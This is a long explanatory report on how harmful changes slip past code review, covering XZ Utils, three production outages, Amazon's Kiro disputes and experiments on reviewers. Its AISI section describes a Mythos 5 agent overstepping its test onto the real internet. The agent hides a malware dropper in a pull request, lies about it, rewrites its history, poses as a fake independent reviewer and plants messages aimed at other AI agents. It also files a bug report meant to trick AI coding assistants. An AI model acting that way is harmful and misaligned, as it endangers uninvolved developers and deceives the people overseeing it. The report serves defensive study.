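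Someone reading every diff in the repository would have seen only part of this. The harmful code was inside files that passed for compressed test data, which nobody can read by eye. The instruction that activated it during a build was in the release files that Linux distributors download, but not in the repository. Release files often differ from the repository for innocent reasons, so few people compared them. This is therefore only partly a case of a fully disclosed change, since anyone could have found the instruction in the release files but the project's history didn't record it.

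Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, discovered the backdoor while measuring performance. He noticed that remote logins used a surprising amount of processor time and took about half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to the compression package and published his findings on a security mailing list on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoored releases had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers use.

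A comparison of the release files with the repository, like the one BitMover made between its two copies, would have shown the added instruction. Reproducible builds alone would not have helped, because honest builders working from the same release files would all have produced the same backdoor. A rule requiring a maintainer's approval would not have stopped the attack either, because the attacker was a maintainer.

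### An AI agent's attempt in July 2026

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was comparing two cyber ranges. These are simulated networks where an agent practises breaking in, and the agent's task was to find a protected piece of data. Seven models made a total of 122 attempts. In 10 of those attempts, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

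Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These figures aren't a sound basis for comparing the two models' failure rates because AISI hasn't established that it tested them under matching conditions, as The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

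That agent had failed to reach the data by the permitted means. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), it searched GitHub for anything connected with the exercise and found a developer whose email domain matched one it had seen inside the test network. It wrongly concluded that a machine in the exercise would install updates to that developer's software, so it decided to put malicious code into the software and wait for the update to arrive. The developer had nothing to do with AISI or the test.

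The agent opened a pull request on the developer's network-scanning program, myNetwork. The description offered a fix for a crash, and the change included a working one, along with a dropper, a small program that installs other malware. The agent also said it had reviewed its own work and thought it was ready to merge. The Hacker News reports that the harmful part was designed to stay inactive during the project's automatic checks, so passing them would not have shown that the change was safe. If the maintainer had merged it, the malware could have reached anyone working on the program and later anyone who downloaded it.

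Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, came across the pull request by chance. More than 20 companies had turned him down for internships, and he was looking for projects to contribute to so he would have work to show. He posted a public warning that the change contained a hidden malware dropper. His interview with Reuters appears in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*.

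The agent denied it. It replaced the malicious code, rewrote its branch's history to remove the earlier version, and said that what Demir had seen was accidentally left over from private testing. According to The Hacker News, the replacement was also malicious, and the agent went through three versions in all as people objected. Anyone who later read only the current diff would not have seen the code Demir had warned about.

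The agent also used a second account to pose as a user of the program, an engineer in Germany. The supposed engineer said she had reviewed the code herself and found no malware, and the agent's first account thanked her for the independent verification. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a diagram in AISI's technical report that includes a summary of the agent's reasoning at this point. According to that summary, the agent planned to post the second opinion a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that the two wouldn't look coordinated. It also emailed two developers under made-up identities and left a fake automatic message telling other AI agents that the pull request was already approved and only needed merging.

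Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check his suspicions, and it confirmed them. The maintainer eventually agreed with him and rejected the change "for security reasons". The whole effort lasted about 34 hours.

AISI found out separately on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff investigated, found the pull request and shut down every run within an hour of the alert. The agent had been active since 25 July. AISI had a record of its actions, but no system was checking that record during the test.

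### Whether reading or running the code exposed it

Accounts of the incident disagree on what revealed the harm. The Hacker News credits a human who read the diff and publicly pointed out the harm. SC Media says that Demir also ran the code in an isolated environment before he was sure. AISI's summary mentions the failed pull request and then immediately mentions a member of the public who opened suspect code in isolation, so a reader could easily assume that the isolated run caused the pull request to fail.

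AISI's technical report points to a different explanation. In the diagram that Willison describes, the isolated run appears under another of the agent's attacks, a fake bug report with instructions meant to trick AI coding assistants into running a malicious script. SC Media says this bug report was in a second project by the same developer. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* also says that the code tested in isolation came from a malicious bug report. While the code ran, the agent briefly had full control inside the tester's container, a walled-off part of the machine, and looked there for GitHub passwords but found none.

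So reading the change exposed the pull request, and running code in isolation either confirmed the suspicion or concerned a different attack. AISI says that even with the bug report, the person suspected the code before opening it. SC Media's version, in which Demir ran the code to settle his doubts, is compatible with this because he had already posted his warning.

Of the three cases, this one most clearly supports reading the diff, but the person who caught the malware that way, Demir, was an outsider whom nobody had asked to review anything. No published account suggests that the maintainer had spotted it before he did. Demir could read the change only because the project was public, and outsiders can't read a company's private code.

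The security firm Red Sky Alliance says the reviewer had a chance to catch the malware only because GitHub holds back automatic checks on a newcomer's pull request until a maintainer approves them. AISI's summary doesn't mention this pause. It may have given the reviewer more time, but it probably didn't reveal anything, since the harmful part was designed to stay inactive during those checks.

### How far the incident generalises

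AISI cautions that it deliberately switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity and gave the agents open internet access, to measure the most that the models could do. Neither model is available to the public in that form. AISI also says that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

In some runs, the task was also faulty because agents on the harder range received the instructions for the easier one. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, explains that these instructions ruled out the intended solution, which made the task very difficult or impossible within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more extreme methods. But this can't be the full explanation, because agents also overstepped in other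 runs where they had the instructions they needed.

AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the wider internet, because it had not thought such instructions necessary. After reading the published prompt, the security expert Schneier wrote in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that he thought the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking them. If he is right, clearer instructions might prevent much of this behaviour.

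Later tests are evidence against relying on that. In October, AISI (2026) published a follow-up investigation, and Anthropic published its own. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, AISI found that Mythos 5 kept attacking after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people with no part in the test. When asked whether continuing would cause harm, the model often acknowledged the risk and continued anyway. In its reasoning, the model frequently treated real targets as simulated, which leaves some doubt about what it "believed", but such a belief would not make the maintainers it attacked any safer.

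Anthropic's report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), counts nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions, as AISI's figures imply. Its researchers also replayed the main run from a chosen point. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. The replays placed each model in that situation, so 83% is not the rate at which Mythos 5 attacks real projects in general. The results suggest that the choice of model makes a large difference and that the original attack was not a fluke.

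The incident shows, as the contests could not, that an agent can try to deceive a real project's reviewers without being told to. The agent wrote a misleading change, defended it in argument and created a fake second reviewer to approve it. Many projects treat a second approval as a safeguard, but it works only if the project knows who its reviewers are, because an agent that can open accounts can supply as many approvals as it likes.

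### How close the attempts came

AISI judges that several of the attempts nearly succeeded, and that alert people stopped them where no technical safeguard would reliably have done so. That seems right for the pull request. If Demir had found an internship that summer, or had given in when two strangers told him he was wrong, the decision would have rested with a maintainer. The maintainer might still have refused, but he would have had a working bug fix and a recommendation from an apparent user of the program.

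Red Sky Alliance, citing Anthropic's review of its own tests, reports that in a different Mythos 5 run the model published malware on PyPI, a public site from which programmers download Python packages. PyPI doesn't require a reviewer to accept a new package, and within an hour 15 real systems had downloaded and run the malware. The two attacks were too different for a strict comparison, but the myNetwork maintainer's power to refuse clearly mattered.

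Disclosure helped in the Linux and myNetwork cases, where people could read the suspicious lines and recognise what they did. In XZ Utils it helped mainly after the event, when Freund and others could examine the public files to learn how the backdoor worked. But only Demir was first alerted by the change itself. In the other cases, BitMover's check flagged a file without anyone understanding its contents, Freund noticed a delay, and AISI's staff learned what their own agent was doing from its network traffic.

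Three cases are too few to show how often reading a change exposes hidden harm, and they are unrepresentative. When a maintainer quickly recognizes a malicious pull request and closes it, nobody writes a report, so the famous cases probably understate how much harm ordinary reading prevents. Attempts that fooled everyone are also missing, and nobody knows how many there are. The cases still support using checks that work even if no one understands the change, such as comparing a release with its repository or watching for connections that a program has no reason to make.

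## Approved changes that failed only in production

Most harmful changes aren't attacks. Some of the largest outages of recent years began with ordinary changes that had gone through a company's release process and failed only in production, the live system that serves real users. In the three outages below, the failure came from how a program handled a setting or a data file, rather than from code alone.

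### Why a setting is harder to review than code

A reviewer who knows the programming language can usually work out what a line of code does, at least locally. But a setting is only a name and a value, and its effect depends on the programs that read it. Those programs may be in other projects, belong to other teams or run in several versions at once. A different reminder program could have read the library's 0 as "on the due date".

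Settings also tend to reach users faster than code. A company may release new code over days but change a setting everywhere in seconds. Companies often use settings because of this speed, which lets an operator block a new kind of attack or raise a customer's limit without waiting for a release.

Settings are easier to check in one respect, since a program can reject any value outside an allowed range. This stops values that are wrong everywhere, such as a negative number of days, but not an allowed value that is harmful in one particular system.

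### A one-digit change to a retry setting

Suppose a shop's website runs on four services, which are programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. The first receives a customer's request, each service calls the next, and the fourth queries a database. All four read the same default for how many times to retry a failed call. An agent raises this default from 1 to 3 to handle brief network faults. The diff shows one changed digit, and the reviewer reasonably concludes that a failed call will now be retried up to two more times.

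With one retry, each service makes up to two attempts. If the database is down, the fourth service tries it twice for every call it receives, then returns an error. The third service then calls the fourth again, which brings the total to four database calls. The second service doubles that to eight and the first to 16, or 2^4. With three retries, each service makes up to four attempts, so a single customer's request can cause up to 4^4, or 256, database calls. The change therefore multiplies the worst-case load by 16, but the reviewer was thinking of one service, where it only doubles the attempts from two to four.

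On most days nobody would notice. Suppose that each database call fails independently with probability *q* and that nothing else fails. The services then keep trying until a call succeeds or they run out of attempts, so the average number of database calls per request is

(1 − *q*^*N*) / (1 − *q*)

where *N* is 16 with the old setting and 256 with the new one.

| Share of database calls that fail | Average calls per request, one retry | Average calls per request, three retries |
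|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 14.9 | 92.4 |
| 100% | 16 | 256 |

Even when half of all database calls fail, the two settings produce nearly the same load. The difference appears only when the database has almost stopped working, when it can least handle extra calls. Those calls can then keep it from recovering and turn a short fault into a long outage. Real services usually set a time limit on requests, so few would get near 256 calls, but the load could still rise severalfold.

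Engineers often let only one service in a chain retry. They also use exponential backoff, in which a program waits longer after each failed attempt, usually with some randomness so that thousands of programs don't all retry at once. A reviewer who thought of the chain could ask for either of these, or for a test with the database switched off, but the diff doesn't show that there is a chain.

### Google Cloud: code that never ran during its rollout

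On 12 June 2025, many of Google's cloud services began rejecting requests around the world. Google's incident report, reproduced in full in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the outage to a feature that Google added to Service Control on 29 May. Service Control checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's limits. The new code crashed if it read a policy with blank fields.

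Google released the code region by region without problems because the faulty part would run only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the database that Service Control reads. Google's systems copied the policy worldwide within seconds. Service Control then crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again.

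A reviewer of the code could in principle have asked what would happen if a field was blank. The problem would have been much harder to spot when reviewing the policy change, because the reviewer would have had to know that blank fields would crash code that had been running without problems for two weeks.

Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. They had a "red button", a switch prepared in advance for turning off that part of Service Control, and finished applying it everywhere within 40 minutes. But Service Control had no randomised exponential backoff to spread out its restarts, and in some of the larger regions many copies restarted at once and overloaded the database. One region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) guesses that missing backoff is hard to test for, because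 a system rarely runs in the state where backoff matters. The shop's system also rarely runs in the state where its retry setting matters.

The whole outage lasted three hours, according to Google's preliminary timeline in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025). The outage also disabled the service Google uses to announce outages, so the first public notice came about an hour late. Some customers lost their own monitoring too, because it ran on Google Cloud.

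### Cloudflare: a permissions change that enlarged a file

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019 on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare (2025) attributes the outage to a change to database permissions. Users already had indirect access to certain underlying tables. At 11:05 UTC, the company began making this access explicit, a sensible security improvement that would let it apply limits and permissions more precisely.

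One automatic query depended on the old permissions. Every five minutes, it listed a table's columns to produce a "feature file", the list of traits that a machine-learning model uses to tell bots from human visitors. The query didn't specify a database, because until then only one had appeared in the results. With the new permissions, it also returned columns from the underlying tables, which filled the file with duplicates.

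The software that routes Cloudflare's traffic had a limit of 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use. When the enlarged file exceeded the limit, the software failed instead of rejecting the file and keeping the old one. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled, though going from about 60 features to more than 200 would more than triple it.)

The permissions change contained nothing about bots, files or limits, so to predict the outage, a reviewer would have needed to know about a query in one system and a size limit in another. Cloudflare says it applied the change gradually but doesn't describe any tests the change passed beforehand.

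The gradual rollout made the cause harder to find. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part of the database that already had the new permissions, so Cloudflare's network failed, recovered and failed again as good and bad files went out. This looked more like an attack than a bad release, and by coincidence the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, also went down. Errors began 15 to 23 minutes after the change (Cloudflare gives two starting times), but engineers didn't stop the bad files until 14:24. Most traffic had recovered by 14:30, and every service was back to normal at 17:06.

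### CrowdStrike: a mismatch that lasted almost five months

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software includes a sensor that runs in the kernel, the innermost part of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike updates the sensor's code occasionally, but far more often it sends out small content files that give the existing code new patterns of suspicious activity to look for. The company stresses that these files are configuration data, not code.

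According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a sensor version released in February 2024 could look for a new class of attack. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. This was harmless as long as no content file examined the 21st. In the company's tests, the field for the 21st input always contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value.

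CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes automated and manual testing of the sensor, followed by use inside the company, release to early adopters, and then release to everyone. One sensor feature passed a stress test on 5 March, and four content updates for it in March and April worked as expected. But the 19 July update gave a specific pattern for the 21st input. An automatic validator checked the update against the definition, which listed 21 inputs, and accepted it. Windows crashed when sensors tried to read the 21st input, which didn't exist.

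The sensor had been on customers' machines for 142 days when CrowdStrike released the update. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million devices had already crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but it included many at hospitals and airlines. A machine that crashed every time it started often couldn't download the correction, so somebody had to repair it by hand. About 99% of sensors were back online ten days later.

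A careful reader of the July update would probably have approved it, since it agreed with the official definition. CrowdStrike says it relied partly on the success of earlier updates when it released this one. None of those updates had used the 21st input, so their success was no evidence that the input worked.

None of the three companies describes what a human reviewer of the faulty change saw or thought, so their reports are good evidence of how release checks failed but weaker evidence of what people missed. The companies wrote the reports after finding the cause, which makes the faults look easier to spot than they were. As with the accounts of real attacks, readers can't calculate a failure rate from these reports, because the companies don't report the changes that the same checks stopped.

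### Research on settings that fail late

At Google and CrowdStrike, faulty code lay unused until new data reached it. A wrong setting can also lie unused until the code needs it, which researchers call a latent configuration error. For example, a system with a mistyped address for its backup server may run well for years until the main server fails.

In *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (OSDI 2016), Tianyin Xu and colleagues studied such errors in widely used server software, focusing on settings that affect how reliably a system runs and recovers. Depending on the system, between 14.0% and 93.2% of these settings had no dedicated code to check them at start-up. Their tool, PCHECK, finds the code that will eventually use a setting and safely imitates running it as soon as the system starts. PCHECK detected more than 75% of the real errors they tried it on,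 including 37 previously unreported ones.

Checking a configuration value on its own can miss a fault in the code that a valid value triggers. In *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (2020), Xudong Sun and colleagues therefore ran developers' existing software tests with the settings intended for production. This can expose dormant faults in the code as well as mistakes in the settings.

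CrowdStrike adopted a similar remedy after its outage. It now tests every new content file instead of only the first of each type, and its automated tests put a specific pattern in every field. Either measure could have revealed the missing input. Similar testing would find the shop's retry problem only if it included all four services and a failing database, and few teams would set that up for a one-digit change.

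### Staged rollouts, feature flags and rollback

Besides staged rollouts, release engineers commonly use feature flags and automatic rollback to limit the damage from changes that nobody fully understands. A feature flag is a switch that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release, so a team can install the code everywhere while it is off and then turn it on for a few users at a time. With automatic rollback, a monitoring system compares measures such as error rates before and after a change and restores the previous version if they get worse.

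All three can work without anyone predicting the harm, but only if the harm appears in a part of the system that the team is still watching.

Google and CrowdStrike both released their faulty code in stages, but neither rollout revealed the fault because nothing triggered it before the rollout ended. The trigger came 14 days after the release at Google and 142 days after it at CrowdStrike. A longer rollout might have caught Google's fault, but few companies could extend every rollout to the roughly five months that catching CrowdStrike's would have taken.

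Releasing the triggers in stages would have helped much more. Both triggers were themselves changes, and both companies sent them out everywhere at once. If Google had copied the policy to one region and waited ten minutes, only that region would have crashed. If CrowdStrike had sent the content file to a thousand machines first, about a thousand machines would have crashed instead of millions. CrowdStrike now sends content files to larger and larger groups of machines, and Google said it would copy such data in steps, with time to detect problems.

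Cloudflare staged the change that caused its outage, and the harm appeared within minutes, while the rollout was still under way. But each part of the database could produce a file for the entire network, so updating a small share of the database put all of Cloudflare's traffic at risk. Automatic rollback might not have helped either if it had monitored only the database, which was working as intended. Releasing the feature file itself in stages would have limited the damage, but Cloudflare says it has to distribute the file quickly because attackers keep changing their methods. Cloudflare said it would check its own generated files as strictly as files from users and add more switches for turning features off across the network.

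Google says that a feature flag would have let it catch the fault in staging, before the code reached customers. This is plausible, but it depends on when Google turned the feature on. If the flag had still been off for most customers on 12 June, the blank fields would have done little harm, and Google could have found the problem when the code crashed for its internal projects. But if Google had finished turning the feature on by 11 June, after a rollout in which no policy had blank fields, the outage would have happened anyway. The flag would then have been mainly a quick way to turn the feature off, which Google's red button already provided.

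These methods are weakest when the trigger isn't a change anyone makes. The shop could release its new retry setting to 1% of its servers, then 10%, then all of them over a month, and see no difference as long as the database stayed healthy. When the database eventually failed, there would be no recent release to roll back, and the engineers on duty would have little reason to suspect a digit a colleague had approved months before. A better defence is fault injection, in which the team deliberately makes the database unavailable in a test system and watches the load. Like tests for hidden triggers, it covers only the failures somebody thought to cause.

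### Outages linked to AI agents

None of the three companies attributes its faulty change to an AI agent. The best-known reports of agents causing outages concern Amazon, which disputes them.

In February 2026, the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed employees, reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025. The Standard's summary of the report, *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, says that engineers let Kiro make certain changes, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was down for 13 hours.

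In its reply, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, meaning wrongly set access permissions, and said the same could happen with any tool or with manual work. It said the disruption was extremely limited, affecting only a cloud cost-tracking tool in one of its 39 regions, and that it had received no customer inquiries about it. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false.

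These accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. Wrong permissions would explain why Kiro could delete the environment but not why it chose to. A person with the same permissions might have made the same choice, but Amazon didn't discuss the choice in its reply.

Probably nobody approved the deletion. According to a report by The Verge quoted in Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, Kiro normally needs two people to sign off on its changes, but in this case it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than intended. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production, which suggests that nobody else had to review this change. If so, the outage is evidence about what happens without review, and we can learn little from it about changes that reviewers see and misjudge.

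A second dispute began in March 2026, after four serious incidents hit Amazon's shopping website in one week. In the longest, customers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. Amazon said at the time that the cause was "a software code deployment" (Fortune, 2026). The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that someone removed this reference before the meeting. The removal could have been a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment, and public sources don't establish which.

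Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. The reply may not contradict the note, because the note covered several months and the reply covered only about a week.

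In the wiki incident, the AI's contribution might not have appeared in any diff. If the engineer made the change by hand, a colleague would have seen a human's work and had no reason to check where the advice came from. Amazon hasn't published enough detail to tell whether any colleague reviewed the change.

Press reports also said Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies this, but Roytburg cites a note, obtained by CNBC, in which the executive in charge announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site.

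Neither dispute provides a documented case in which an agent wrote a change, a person read and approved it, and it then failed in production. Such cases have very likely occurred at companies where AI writes most of the new code, but outage reports rarely identify the author of the faulty line. Amazon has said it sees no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. The Register, quoted in Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, noted that Amazon has provided no data that would let outsiders check. To find out, a company would have to compare failure rates for AI-written and human-written changes of similar size and risk, and record who reviewed each one.

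## How well human reviewers find harmful changes

Experiments can measure how often reviewers catch harmful changes, because researchers plant the faults themselves and count how many people find them. Contests, real attacks and outage reports don't give this rate. The newest experiments study people checking AI-written code, or code they believe an AI wrote, and the older ones study ordinary code review. None measures how often people catch harm that an agent has deliberately hidden.

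### Checking an agent's code after the tests pass

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills build six small features, each a single function, with a coding agent. A written brief listed all the requirements for each feature. Participants could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. The code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but still passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

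Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were about as confident when they had fixed the defect as when they hadn't, so a manager could have learned very little by asking reviewers how sure they were.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the reviewers went beyond the compulsory checks, but often in a way that couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, for example, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a cancelled charge would not reveal the error, but a reviewer could find it by testing a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

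In 23 cases, participants did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In another 40, they looked into risks specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. In five cases, they had that evidence on the screen but didn't realise what it meant. In four more, they noticed the defect but failed to repair it.

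The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent almost twice as long on tasks where they recognised the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so this doesn't show that reading more slowly helps reviewers find defects.

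Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They chose better tests and understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement. One participant also said that after failing a task they had felt good about, they saw the later ones as possible traps. Reviewers at work seldom get such feedback, because a fault they approved may surface months later or never.

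A failed check also seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

### Code that carries an AI label

Reviewers might read code more carefully if they know that an AI wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all the code before AI coding tools became common, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. Some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without, so differences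 in the code couldn't explain the result.

Reviewers looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 15 seconds (60%) for a complex passage of 25 lines. Many also said they had read it more thoroughly, but their eye movements didn't support this. People's eyes make shorter jumps when they read line by line than when they skim, and the label didn't change the length of the jumps.

The researchers planted faults but didn't score whether anyone found them. The extra seconds may have helped, since Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. The jumps are only an indirect measure of care.

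The interviews suggest that what reviewers look for depends on what they expect from an AI. One test manager expected logical errors from humans and mainly quality problems from AI, and so gave the labelled code little attention unless there was spare time. Others expected AI code to pass the tests and still be wrong, so they concentrated on its logic. Fourteen participants used the prompt printed in the label, and seven of these treated it as a rough specification, checking the code against it to see whether the tool had done as asked.

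### Familiar and unfamiliar security flaws

Experiments on ordinary code review have used larger samples and flaws that an attacker could exploit. For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues recruited 146 people online, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. The participants reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The researchers told them the study was about code review but didn't mention security.

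The change contained one of two flaws, each caused by accepting a user's input without checking it. In one version, the program put the input straight into a database command, which allows SQL injection, an attack that many textbooks describe. In the other, the program accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could enter a negative number to gain an unfair benefit.

Of the 80 people who got the textbook flaw, 52 (65%) found it, compared with 14 of the 66 who got the unchecked number (21% by the paper's counts, although its text gives 18%). The two flaws have the same cause and similar remedies, so the gap suggests that reviewers mostly find flaws they have learned to recognise, and that a saboteur would be caught less often by using flaws that aren't in textbooks.

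The researchers then told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. On the second look, 13 of 28 people found the textbook flaw, but only seven of 52 found the unchecked number. In total, 60 people, or 41% of the sample, missed the flaw both times, although the change was short and they had been told before the second look that it contained one.

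The participants' explanations help distinguish lack of attention from lack of knowledge. Those who succeeded on the second attempt mostly said they had been looking for other things the first time. Some who failed twice said they didn't know that such code was a vulnerability. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug. Eight explanations for missing the unchecked number were that the reviewer had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability, so finding one problem can evidently lead a reviewer to stop looking for others.

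An earlier study by Edmundson and colleagues (2013) also suggests that paying attention to security isn't enough. People manually reviewed web applications specifically for security, and the code contained SQL injection flaws. Braz and colleagues summarise the reviews as having relatively low effectiveness.

### Asking reviewers to think about security

In the 2021 experiment, the people who received the warning also got a second look at the code, so the warning may not explain all of the improvement. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by giving separate groups different instructions from the start. The 150 participants reviewed a 160-line change that let users register on a website. The change contained two flaws. The program could write a user's unencrypted password to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers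 can break.

The researchers gave one group no special instructions and asked the other three to look for security issues. One of those three also received a general checklist of 22 items, and another received a checklist of seven items that the researchers had tailored to this change. Both checklists included items that pointed to the two flaws.

| Planted flaw | No special instructions | Asked to look for security issues | Same, with 22-item checklist | Same, with tailored 7-item checklist |
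|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password in the error log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) | 16 of 35 (46%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Outdated password protection | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) | 20 of 35 (57%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The request raised the probability that reviewers found a flaw from 12% to 54%, a very large effect for something that takes almost no effort. For the two flaws together, the group without instructions found 8 and missed 58, while the other three groups found 127 and missed 107. Braz and colleagues report that the request made reviewers eight times as likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds (flaws found divided by flaws missed). The probability rose to about four and a half times its original level.

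The checklists brought no significant further improvement, even though the tailored one nearly told people where to look. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points, so it doesn't prove that checklists are useless. But a checklist can't help someone much if they don't know enough to answer its questions. Among those asked to look for security issues, the main reason people gave for missing the outdated method was a lack of knowledge or experience.

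The same group also surveyed 182 practitioners for *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022). When asked which issues they focus on during review, only nine mentioned security. When a later question raised it, 111 said they always consider it. They may have been exaggerating, or they may regard security as too obvious to mention, but the experiments suggest that many reviewers don't look for it until somebody asks them to.

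An organisation could add the request to every review of an agent's work. It might become less effective after many repetitions, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this. Both experiments also raised the topic of security, which is only one kind of harm. A reviewer told to look for vulnerabilities might not have noticed that a 0 would switch off a library's reminders.

### Where automated comments send the reviewer

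Many reviewers now start from AI-written comments. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how this affects them. Twenty-nine participants with professional experience completed 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs in which the researchers had planted quality issues. Most of the issues made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it work incorrectly.

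Reviewers started a third of the reviews without any comments and another third with comments from GPT-4, a leading model at the time. In the remaining third, they started with comments that identified every planted issue. The researchers had written these comments themselves but presented them as automatically generated.

Reviewers who started from scratch found a median of 50% of the planted issues. Those who started from GPT-4's comments also reported a median of 50%, but the comments already contained 42% on average, and the reviewers added barely any themselves. They reported more minor issues but saved no time, because they had to work out whether each comment was right.

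If the comments had simply added to what reviewers find alone, the result should have been better. If a reviewer finds half the issues and the tool independently finds 42%, together they would miss 0.5 × 0.58, or 29%, and find 71%. This comparison is rough because it mixes a median with an average. The shortfall could also be innocent, since the tool may have found the same easy issues that people would have found without it.

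Where reviewers commented suggests that the automated comments also influenced where they looked. Without automated comments, different reviewers of the same program commented on different lines, 484 in total. The total was 371 with GPT-4's comments and 407 with a complete set that covered every planted issue. In both cases, reviewers mostly stayed on the lines already marked for them. Newer tools may miss fewer issues than GPT-4, but this tendency wouldn't necessarily disappear, since it also occurred with the complete set. Reviewers who rely on a tool would be least likely to look at the issues it still missed.

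In one program, a function that should have converted numbers to base 16 used base 8 instead, and GPT-4's comments didn't mention it. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing automated comments only after reviewers have submitted their own. This wouldn't save reviewers any time, but they would still look for problems without being influenced by the automated comments.

### What a second reviewer adds

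The value of a second reviewer depends on whether the two people tend to miss the same things. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer catches a certain flaw 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so at least one catches it 51% of the time. With ten such reviewers, at least one would catch it 97% of the time.

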